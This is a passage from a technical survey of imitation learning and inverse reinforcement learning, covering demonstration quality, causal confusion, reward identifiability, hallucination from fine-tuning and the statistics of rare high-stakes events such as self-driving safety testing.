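Mixing recordings from experienced and inexperienced operators required about 13% more demonstrations than predicted. To match 40 demonstrations from the experienced operators, a team would need about 55 mixed ones instead of the predicted 49. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixture succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 52% for policies trained only on the inexperienced operators. Guo and colleagues tested whether this happened because the training program drew more often on longer recordings, but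 the mixture still required extra demonstrations when they gave every recording equal weight. One explanation that fits their result is that people who work at different speeds take different actions in the same situation. In a test with 40 demonstrations, even combining recordings from the two experienced operators was less useful than using recordings from either one alone.

Poor demonstrations were still worth using if they already existed. Adding 40 demonstrations from inexperienced operators to 40 from experienced ones improved the policy as much as about 18 more experienced demonstrations would have. But each inexperienced demonstration takes longer to record and improves the policy less, so at the 25-second limit, paying inexperienced operators for new demonstrations saves money only if they earn less than a third as much per hour as experienced ones. These results show that a dataset's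 size is a poor measure of how useful it is for training, though the specific figures come from four people and two simulated tasks and would probably differ elsewhere.

### Unlimited demonstrations of one task

While success rates are still rising, it is unclear whether enough data would eliminate the remaining failures. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, tested this in a simulator where they could generate as many demonstrations as they wanted. They wrote programs that control a robot arm in 28 tasks, such as placing blocks, opening drawers and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

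Earlier simulators also used programs to generate demonstrations, but those programs didn't move the arm the way a person would. They often drove it at full speed or added new random noise at every step. Park and Levine's programs pick a plan for each stage of the task and follow it along a smooth path. They vary the grip, speed and strategy from run to run, and occasionally make a mistake and recover. As a result, the action statistics look more like those of human demonstrations.

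The simulator runs at up to 200,000 steps per second on one graphics processor, fast enough to generate new episodes during training and discard the old ones. At the default settings, a run of two million training steps uses 500,000 episodes, or about 2,000 hours of robot time for the task of placing one block. With this much data, failures cannot come from a shortage of demonstrations or from memorising a small set.

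A policy that chose one action at a time, 50 times a second, failed almost completely at placing a single block and at moving a single disk in the Hanoi puzzle. A policy that chose and carried out 25 actions at a time worked on both tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues had found this technique, called action chunking, useful against compounding error. Making fewer decisions leaves fewer chances for errors to build up, but Park and Levine doubt that this is the whole explanation. They also trained a policy that chose each action separately, as the failing policy did, but used an observation from up to nine steps earlier. It performed well, though not as well as the policy with 25-action sequences.

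Part of the trouble seems to be that the demonstrating program follows a plan that the policy cannot infer from the current situation. In two runs, the arm may be in the same place but on its way to different grips. A policy that chooses a new action 50 times a second can switch plans partway through, whereas one that chooses half a second of movement at a time is less likely to. To test this, Park and Levine changed the program so that it drew a new plan at every step. This narrowed the gap between the two kinds of policy but did not close it.

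Park and Levine gave the policies a memory by adding the previous 24 states to their input, which could help them identify the plan they were following. The policies then had a lower training loss and predicted the demonstrated actions with a smaller squared error, but they could do worse when they controlled the arm. Overfitting can't explain this, because the training data were always fresh.

In four versions of the same experiment, every policy received the same information about the arm and the objects, but some inputs, such as the position coordinates, were scaled to be ten times larger or smaller. The losses were almost the same, but the success rates differed substantially.

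In a separate experiment with datasets of fixed size, more data made the policies slightly worse. Park and Levine compared 10,000 episodes with 50,000 on a block task, and 10,000 with 30,000 on a drawer-and-window task. They drew the large and small datasets from the same program and repeated the comparison with four independent samples of each. The smaller sets' advantage was statistically significant and persisted when they made the network four times as large. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) reports similar reversals in simulated single-task tests and suggests that larger datasets can make learning harder by including more varied movements. Park and Levine also suggest, without claiming to have shown it, that a policy that has nearly memorised a small set will follow the closest recorded movement, which keeps it near familiar situations.

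This reversal is consistent with the gains that robot makers have measured. Xiaomi and AgiBot added new places, objects and skills, while Park and Levine added more samples of the same task. Their demonstrations also came from programs, which resemble people only in certain ways, and most of their policies received exact positions instead of camera images. They acknowledge that several of the causes remain unexplained. Still, the experiments show that even a practically unlimited supply of successful demonstrations may not produce a successful policy.

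### Policies that fit equally well

The effect of rescaling looks like a case of underdetermination, in which policies that predict the demonstrator equally well can act differently in the situations they reach on their own. A small example shows how the scale of an input can determine which of these policies the agent learns.

Suppose a table-clearing robot has to move its gripper sideways to a cup. It receives two numbers: x₁, the distance to the cup, and x₂, the distance to the saucer. Its policy sets the movement a by giving each number a weight:

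a = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

In every recording, the cup stands on its saucer, so the distance to the cup (x₁) and the distance to the saucer (x₂) are equal, and both equal the correct movement. Any two weights that add up to 1 therefore fit the recordings perfectly. But the robot is clumsier than the person who recorded the demonstrations, and it eventually knocks a cup off its saucer. It then reaches for the cup if w₁ = 1, for the empty saucer if w₂ = 1, and for the space between them if both weights are one half.

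The data can't determine which of these policies the agent learns, so in this example the training method does. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If both weights start at zero and the loss is the squared error, it ends at the perfect fit with the smallest value of w₁² + w₂², where each weight is one half.

If the saucer's number is multiplied by 10 before training, the fit is perfect whenever w₁ + 10·w₂ = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this are w₁ = 1/101 and w₂ = 10/101. Because w₂ applies to a number ten times as large, the saucer determines 100/101 of the movement, or about 99%. Multiplying by 0.1 instead reduces its share to about 1%. Neither change adds or removes information, and the loss is zero in both cases.

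Park and Levine used the same factors of 10 and 0.1 on their position coordinates. Their networks are far more complicated than this two-weight policy, but the two researchers are fairly confident that the same kind of explanation applies. As a check, they took the states that their policies reached on the Hanoi task and had the demonstrating program make a new plan from each one. The difference between the policy's action and the program's action in those states predicted success better than the error on held-out demonstrations did. It was still an imperfect measure, because a policy can choose a different action that is equally good.

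Experiments on real robots also show how much the learner contributes. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods on the same demonstrations, from one to 50 per task. One was ordinary behaviour cloning with a single network. Another found the recording with the most similar object, moved the gripper to the matching position and replayed the recorded movement. With three demonstrations per task, this replay method did better than any of the others did with 50, including on objects that were not in the recordings. Its designers had built in the assumption that a new mug needs the same treatment as an old one, which happened to suit the tasks. The cloned network was catching up as the data grew, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake the replay method eventually.

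Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had already studied underdetermination in ordinary prediction tasks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets things like the starting weights. The copies were about equally accurate on ordinary held-out data, but their accuracy varied much more on tests designed to differ from the training data, such as eye scans from an unfamiliar type of camera.

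### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine (2019) described a learner that mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause. They imagined a network that learns to drive from images taken inside a car, where a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The driver brakes because somebody is crossing the road, but the light is a simpler signal than a pedestrian, and in the recordings it is nearly always on when the driver is braking.

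Suppose the camera takes ten images per second and the light comes on one image after the driver presses the pedal. In an hour of driving, or 36,000 images, the driver brakes 30 times for three seconds each. A policy that follows the wrong rule, braking whenever the light is on, makes two errors each time because it starts and stops braking one image late. It makes 60 errors in total, so it agrees with the driver on 99.8% of the images. When the policy drives by itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after braking starts.

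A policy that looked for pedestrians but misjudged one image in 200 would drive much more safely than one that didn't look for them, even though it would make three times as many errors on the recordings. Both error rates would be the same with a hundred hours of recorded driving as with one hour.

Unlike the cup and saucer demonstrations, which fit both rules equally well, these recordings contain evidence against the wrong rule, in the images where the driver has just begun to brake. With enough data and a large enough network, the best-fitting policy would use those images to learn when to start braking. But they make up less than 0.1% of the data, so a network that handles them badly has only a slightly higher training loss.

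If the designers cover the light, the network has to learn from the road, so removing information can improve the driving. De Haan and colleagues confirmed this in simulated control tasks and Atari games, where adding the previous action to the learner's observations made the cloned policies worse. A history of past states can have the same effect, because it lets a policy infer the last action and repeat it, which is nearly always right at 50 actions per second. Park and Levine suggest this as one possible reason their policies with memory did badly. They also suggest that a policy with more inputs can end up in an unfamiliar situation in more ways.

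De Haan and colleagues also proposed a way to find the right inputs. They trained a single network that could work with any subset of them, so that each subset gave a candidate policy. They then selected a policy either by running the candidates and comparing their rewards or by asking an expert what to do in situations where the candidates chose different actions. Asking the expert resembles DAgger, except that it uses the answers to select a policy instead of adding them to the training set. In the car example, the obvious question for the expert is what to do when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off.

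## Inferring the demonstrator's goal from the demonstrated actions

A driving network that has learned only when drivers brake needs an expert to specify how it should respond to a pedestrian when the dashboard light is off. If it had also learned why drivers brake, it could infer the correct response without the expert.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reason for the demonstrator's actions as a reward function, which the agent then learns to maximise. The agent may even find a better way to earn a high reward than the demonstrator's. Economists also infer preferences to predict what people will do in new conditions. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new tax on financial transactions. Investors made all their past trades without the tax, so to predict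 its effect, one has to know why they trade.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell define the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They call its main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

### A plate with three places to go

Suppose a plate can be on the table, in the sink or on the floor. While it is on the table, a person can leave it there, carry it to the sink or push it onto the floor. Once it is in the sink or on the floor, it stays there. Each step earns a reward that depends only on where the plate is. The demonstrator always carries the plate to the sink. This fully describes the demonstrator's behaviour, because the demonstrator only has a choice while the plate is on the table.

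That behaviour is optimal whenever the sink's reward is at least as high as the other two. The record implies nothing else, so all three of these reward functions fit it:

| Table | Sink | Floor | Best action if the sink is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −10 | Leave the plate |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Push it off the edge |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The last row fits any record of demonstrated actions because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere.

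Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This excludes a reward of zero everywhere, but it does not protect the plate. Suppose rewards can range from −1 to 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and we measure the separation by the smallest loss that a single wrong action could cause the demonstrator. The best choice is then 1 for the sink and −1 for the table, while the floor can have any value from −1 to 0.8. Under nearly all of these rewards, a robot that found the sink blocked would push the plate onto the floor.

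As long as the sink is free, the first two rewards in the table lead to the same behaviour, so the learner can pick either. Similarly, the algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, but its policy performs almost as well as the expert's under that function.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for when the ambiguity is harmless. Let f(R) be the unlimited data that a demonstrator with reward R would produce, and g(R) the result the designers want to compute from the reward, such as a policy for a new kitchen. The data are sufficient if, for every two rewards:

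f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The first two rewards in the table pass this test for a kitchen with a free sink but fail it for one with a blocked sink.

Demonstrators who sometimes depart from the best action can reveal more about their goal, provided that the learner knows what governs those departures. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour, weighted by a number λ. Such a demonstrator chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), where Q is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. If one action is 100 times as common as another in the same situation, its Q is higher by λ·ln 100, or about 4.6λ. How often people push plates off the table would then help to show how much they mind broken plates.

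But even exact frequencies leave a gap. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on both consists of n·k numbers. The frequencies supply k − 1 independent numbers per state, because they must add up to 1, so n numbers remain free. Cao and colleagues prove that one can choose any value v(s) for each state and still explain the behaviour exactly, with the reward:

r(s, a) = λ · ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · E[v(s′)]

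Here s′ is the next state. The gap exists because a demonstrator can favour an action for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and the frequencies reflect only the two combined.

### When the environment changes

Ng and Russell, with Daishi Harada, had already described much the same freedom in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). They were studying how designers can add extra rewards to speed up training without changing which policy is best. Their answer, now called potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and changes the reward to:

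r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a long run, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), because the first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. The total discounted reward of every run from the same starting state changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

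An inferred reward may contain shaping of this kind, which can mislead the agent when the environment changes. Suppose a robot at the table must turn left or right with a plate, and that the sink is on the left and the rubbish bin on the right. The plate stays wherever the robot puts it. The true reward r is 1 for each step that the plate spends in the sink. With γ at 0.9, we can shape it by setting Φ to 9 for the table, 10 for the sink and 0 for the bin:

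| | r | r′ |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left from the table | 0 | 0 |
| Turning right from the table | 0 | −9 |
| Each step in the sink | 1 | 0 |
| Each step in the bin | 0 | 0 |

Turning left is better by 9 points under both rewards. Suppose somebody then swaps the sink and the bin. Under r the robot should now turn right, which earns 9 points in total. Under r′ turning right still loses 9 points, so the robot turns left and throws the plate away. This happens because r′ contains only a penalty for not doing what the demonstrator did, and not the goal itself.

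If the robot recalculated the shaping terms from where the plate actually ended up, r′ would give the right answer in the new kitchen too. But nothing in the demonstrations would make it do so. Skalse and colleagues show that the data do not constrain the reward for impossible transitions at all, and in the old kitchen it was impossible to reach the bin by turning left.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by making the inferred reward depend only on the current state, while a separate part of their network absorbs the shaping. They prove that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a technical condition, the inferred reward leads to the same best policy as the true reward under any dynamics. In experiments, they inferred a reward in one simulated environment and used it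 to train a new policy in another with very different dynamics. These state-only rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. However, the restriction assumes something about what people want, and the assumption is wrong if they also care how the plate reached the sink.

### Watching demonstrators in different circumstances

Watching people pursue the same goal in different circumstances can also reduce the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators can be enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, which has no effect on behaviour. The two must share a reward function and either discount the future at different rates or act in sufficiently different environments.

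For example, suppose λ = 1 in the kitchen with the sink on the left. A patient demonstrator with γ = 0.9 would turn left 99.99% of the time under either r or r′. For an impatient demonstrator with γ = 0.5, the plate's time in the sink is worth only 1 point in total, so they would turn left about 73% of the time under r. Under r′, turning right would still lose them 9 points, so they would still turn left 99.99% of the time. A few dozen observations of the impatient demonstrator would therefore show that r′ is wrong.

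Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations under two discount factors determine the whole reward if and only if the matrix formed from the differences between the actions' transition probabilities has a rank one less than the number of states. The kitchen has three states, so the rank must be 2, but it is only 1 because the robot has a choice only at the table. The demonstrations don't determine the reward for the step at the table, which the robot gets whichever way it turns.

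They also prove that no number of demonstrators can determine the reward if the state includes a feature that changes by itself, such as the weather. Whether a person loves or hates rain need not affect how they wash up. This ambiguity is harmless until the agent can influence something that the demonstrators could not. If the people who recorded the table-clearing had no effect on when the diners left, their recordings can't show whether they wanted the diners to leave. A robot that learns from these recordings and can speak might then start asking diners to leave.

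*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, considers a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches the demonstrator. The number of environments it needs to determine the rewards of d states to within ε grows only with the logarithm of d/ε. At ε = 0.01, going from a thousand states to a million multiplies that number by about 1.6. But the demonstrator has to act well in every environment the learner picks, including strange ones.

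The learner also has to know how the demonstrator discounts future rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers environments in which every run ends after a limited number of steps. If the demonstrator discounts the next step differently from the agent that will use the inferred reward, then for any reward there is another that explains the demonstrator's behaviour equally well but has a different best policy for the agent.

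### Demonstrators who make mistakes

All these results assume that demonstrators are good at getting what they want, apart from lapses that follow a known rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's policy π comes from a reward function R and a planner p, the process that turns wants into actions, with all its biases. An observer can see what the person does, π = p(R), but not p or R.
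2. Suppose the observer knows π completely, including what the person would do in situations that never came up. Further observation, in this environment or any other, then adds nothing.
3. For every reward function there is some planner that would produce π from it. So π alone rules out no reward function at all.
4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this, because some of the simplest pairs of planner and reward are absurd.
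5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.

The argument relies mainly on three absurd pairs of a planner and a reward. Let π be the person's policy, and let R_π be a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Someone who carries plates to the sink might be a rational agent with the reward R_π, or an anti-rational agent, which always picks the lowest-scoring action, with the reward −R_π. They might also be indifferent, with a reward of zero and a planner that produces π regardless of the reward. All three agents behave identically in every situation.

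Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for π is a million bits long. Any pair that explains π contains enough information to compute it, so the pair's program can't be much shorter. Each absurd pair needs only the program for π and a few extra lines, so its length is close to the minimum. The reasonable pair can also be reversed, giving a person with exactly the opposite wants and a planner that gets everything backwards. The reversal takes only a few lines, so the reasonable pair and its reverse are about equally simple.

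The fifth step is a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable pair. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with research on human bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify the size of each error like this. People's judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so they seem to contain information that is not in π. Even without the fifth step, the argument still shows that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's wants from their opposites.

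We can easily reject the mirror image by assuming that people usually get somewhat closer to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would accept this, but they call it a normative assumption, meaning a belief about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, which observation alone can't supply. People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share many such assumptions. In practice, then, ruling out the absurd pairs is less difficult than deciding which of a sensible person's actions were mistakes.

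In a 2018 Alignment Forum essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner could imitate the person from the table alone. To do better than the person, it would also need a model of human error, and with a wrong model it would infer wants that the person doesn't have. For example, someone who loses at chess usually wanted to win, but their moves alone are equally consistent with wanting the game to go as it did.

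### What a model of error can settle

Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they choose better actions more often but not always. Suppose someone leaves a dirty pan to soak on 90% of evenings and washes it on the other 10%. If the rationality parameter λ is 1 and nothing else affects the choice, a learner that assumes noisy rationality would infer that leaving the pan is worth ln 9, or about 2.2 points, more to this person than washing it. But the person may want a clean pan every night and keep putting it off. In that case, more data would make the learner more certain of the wrong conclusion, since the standard error of its estimate would fall from about 0.33 points with 100 evenings of data to about 0.01 with 100,000.

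A different model of choice can reverse the answer. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe one in which a person has a default policy π⁰ and pays a cost for departing from it:

π(a) is proportional to π⁰(a) · exp(r(a)/β)

β sets how costly departures are. Take β = 1. If the person's habit is to leave the pan 90% of the time, the record shows that he or she doesn't care either way. If the habit is 95%, the person has been overcoming it, and washing the pan is worth about 0.75 points more than leaving it. The recordings are the same in all these cases, and the assumption about habit determines whether the robot should wash the pan. With the right assumption, inverse reinforcement learning can separate wants from errors and outperform the demonstrator, but the designers have to get that assumption from somewhere else.

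The way the demonstrator makes decisions may provide evidence of their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls with a very strong hand instead of folding. She may want to win money and think, from the odds, that she has the better hand. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by letting him win, and think, from his confident manner, that he has the better one. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a program, one might be able to tell from its code whether it calculated the odds or assessed Bob's behaviour, but one would still have to know what the variables stood for. That is harder to work out for a human brain.

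What people say is another source of evidence about their goals. Someone who drops a glass and says "oops" has marked the drop as a mistake, and the instruction "never take a plate from someone who is still eating" applies even to dinners that aren't in the dataset. Text also contains many of the shared assumptions people use to judge one another, so a pretrained language model may already have learned that hardly anyone drops glasses on purpose.

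Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies here, because speaking is also part of a person's policy. The learner has to assume that people usually mean what they say and know what they want. That seems much safer than assuming they never procrastinate, but it can still fail for biases that people don't notice in themselves. The instruction about plates also leaves the robot to decide whether a guest who has put down her fork is still eating.

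### Demonstrators who know more than the agent

A demonstrator who makes no mistakes may still be a poor model to copy if the right action depends on something the agent can't see. Suppose a host serves coffee from two identical pots, one of which contains decaffeinated coffee. The host filled the pots and knows which is which. When a guest who avoids caffeine asks for coffee, the host always pours from the decaffeinated pot, which is on the left on half the evenings. If the guest asks whether the coffee is decaffeinated, the host truthfully says yes.

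A robot trained by behavioural cloning that sees only two identical pots learns to pick one at random, so it is wrong half the time, however many evenings the designers record. It also learns to say yes when the guest asks, because the host always said yes. This robot lacks information that the host used, unlike the network in the brake-light example, which did worse because it had extra information.

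Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind analysed this kind of failure in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). They were concerned with sequence models, networks that predict each next item from everything that came before, including the model's own earlier actions. In the recordings, the host's choice is evidence about the coffee:

P(left pot is decaffeinated | host poured from the left) = 1

The robot chose at random, so its choice is not evidence of anything:

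P(left pot is decaffeinated | robot poured from the left) = 1/2

A sequence model trained on the recordings treats its own action as if the host had taken it, and so uses the first probability. Ortega and colleagues call the result a delusion. The model can avoid this by treating its past actions as interventions, meaning actions it chose itself, which give it no new information. They show that a model can learn to do this if the demonstrator corrects it while it acts, much as in DAgger.

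If the host listened in and corrected the robot's answers, the robot would lose its false confidence but still not know which answer was right. It would learn to say yes half the time and no the other half. It would not learn to look for a label on the bottom of the pot, because the host never needs to look and so would never demonstrate it.

An agent that knew the goal could do better. If it knew that the guest should get decaffeinated coffee and that it couldn't tell the pots apart, it could work out that it should look for a label. But to infer that goal from the recordings, the learner has to know what the host knew. If it assumes that the host also saw two identical pots, it will conclude from the equal frequencies that the host didn't care which coffee the guest got.

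A language model trained on example answers written by people is in the robot's position. When a writer confidently states an obscure fact that was missing from the model's earlier training, the model learns to make confident statements even when it lacks the relevant information. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by training a model on question-and-answer sets with different shares of facts that were new to it. The model learned the new facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had learned before this training.

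*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found that when a question is outside a model's knowledge, the model's answer tends to resemble the training answers to other questions outside its knowledge. If those training answers state facts confidently, the model makes up facts and states them confidently, and if they are "I don't know", it gives that answer instead. So whether an example is right depends on the model's knowledge as well as on whether the answer is true. Designers who reuse correct answers to train a model with different knowledge would need to check which answers are within that model's knowledge.

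## Why rare and high-stakes situations are missing from the data

Some situations are too rare to appear in a demonstration dataset, so designers have no examples of them to check. A person can clear up after dinner for decades without seeing a pan of oil catch fire, so even a large set of recordings may never show how to respond. A robot that has learned from those recordings to put dirty pans under the tap might do the same with a burning pan, and the water would spread the fire.

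A pan of burning oil is both rare and high-stakes, but a situation can have one property without the other. A guest in a suit of armour is rare, but a robot that fails to recognise him as a guest and waits in the kitchen does no harm. Carrying hot soup past a toddler is high-stakes because a scald can't be undone, but in a family home it may happen every evening. The recordings can then include thousands of examples, and the difficulty is training a policy that almost never gets it wrong. With burning oil, the designers need the same reliability from very few examples or none.

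### Mistakes that retraining can fix

In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. They care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. He argues that distribution shift is then no longer a serious worry. When new situations appear, the system behaves badly for a while, but developers retrain it on those situations before it does much harm in total.

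He also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost if the system acts well from then on, which makes it similar to the recoverability parameter μ in the analysis of DAgger. Let k be the number of decisions the system makes before retraining catches up, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned system, to the order of:

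ρ · k · √T

Because this grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. If we ignore constants and take ρ = 1 point and k = 100, the formula allows an average loss of 0.1 points per decision over a million decisions and 0.01 over 100 million. But if one decision can burn down a house, and we count that as a loss of a million points, the guarantee becomes useless, because the formula then allows an average loss of 10,000 points per decision even over 100 million decisions.

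The √T comes from a theorem about convex losses, which neural networks don't have, so Christiano relies on an informal argument that retraining would still work for them. He also doesn't think low-stakes settings are safe, because even if every big change had to happen in thousands of tiny steps, things could go badly wrong if people didn't understand the steps. He splits alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem, which he can define, and handling catastrophes, which he is less sure how to formulate.

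The original demonstrations don't have to specify everything in a low-stakes setting, because the designers can add examples after the agent's first mistakes. When the stakes are high, the agent has to act well the first time, or at least recognise that it should stop and ask for help.

### How often recordings capture a rare event

Suppose that oil catches fire in one out of every million episodes of clearing up, and that the episodes are independent. The probability that 100,000 demonstrations include at least one fire is:

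1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

That is about 10%. If a company then sells 100,000 robots and each clears up 1,000 times, about 100 fires will occur in those 100 million episodes.

A single recorded fire would hardly affect training anyway. With 100 steps per demonstration, the dataset has 10 million steps, so giving the right action a probability of only 0.01 at one step adds about 0.0000005 to the average loss. The researchers who trained robots to pour water recommended about 50 demonstrations per room, but recording 50 oil fires by chance would take about 50 million episodes.

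*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same problem in driving. Most driving data contain little information about dangerous events, and the amount of data needed often grows dramatically as the events get rarer. This makes it hard to measure how a change in the policy affects safety, which is the kind of feedback deep learning depends on.

Developers can raise the share of rare situations in their data by searching their logs. *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes such a search at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. An automatic filter selected 6,888 of 6,391,012 miles of driving (0.1%) as possible rare and challenging scenarios. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of these, leaving around 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

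Researchers use "rare" for very different frequencies. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) presents 1,000 nine-second scenarios, including accidents, road closures and bad weather. For other categories, it counts a type as rare if it falls outside the most common types, which together make up 80% of an older dataset. Night driving is rare by this standard, since 88% of the scenarios took place by day, but most drivers have often driven at night.

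*nuReasoning* (2026) also considers danger. A vision-language model rates 30-second clips from 1 to 10, and an unusual sight counts as valuable only if the car has to respond to it, for example by braking or waiting. Routine driving gets 1 or 2, while 9 and 10 are for extremely rare events with an imminent risk of collision or a highly unusual hazard. Searches like these make good use of rare events, but only those that a car has already recorded.

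### What a spotless record proves

Testing runs into the same shortage. Suppose an agent has a probability p of causing a serious accident in each run, and that it completes n independent test runs without one. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, we set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

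After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A robot that clears 100,000 tables without starting a fire could still have a failure rate of 3 in 100,000, or 3,000 fires in 100 million tables.

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 divided by the death rate per mile) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

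That is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since the relative error of a count of x events is about 1.96/√x at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test would detect the difference:

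| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event, to show a rate no higher | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to estimate that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't demonstrate safety before release. They recommended adding simulation, scenario tests and pilot studies, though they expected some uncertainty to remain.

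Waymo has since covered a similar distance by carrying paying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The company still doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance.

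The evidence on more common events is much stronger. For the 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious or fatal injuries per million miles, compared with 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas, or 47 fewer crashes than expected at the human rate. This difference is far larger than the 20% in RAND's example, so detecting it takes far fewer miles. IIHS, the American insurers' safety institute, reports a similar result in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, with 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than among human drivers over about 50 million miles.

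Waymo's figures for single cities show that a short clean record proves little. Waymo (2026) estimates that typical human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. Its cars had none, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as the human drivers would have had a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of the same record. By the rule of three, the record excludes only rates above 0.56 per million miles, more than twice the human rate.

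All these calculations also assume that future driving will be like past driving. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo says that the cities in its data get no significant snow, so the record can't show how the cars would handle a blizzard.

### Situations that nobody recorded

Burning oil is only one of many things that could happen in a kitchen. A pigeon might fly in through the window, a guest might faint into the soup, or the table might collapse. Each is very unlikely, but something of the kind happens fairly often, so we also need the probability that the agent meets a situation of any type that is absent from the data. This probability is called the missing mass. If situation type i comes up with probability pᵢ, the expected missing mass after n samples is:

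Σᵢ pᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

Suppose that 99% of encounters are of familiar types and the other 1% is spread evenly over a million unusual types, so that each unusual type has a probability of one in 100 million. After a million samples, each unusual type still has about a 99% chance of being absent from the data, and the missing mass is about 0.99%. After 100 million samples, that chance has fallen only to 1/e, or about 37%, and the missing mass is about 0.37%. If the company's robots then have another 100 million encounters, about 370,000 will be of types that the training data never included.

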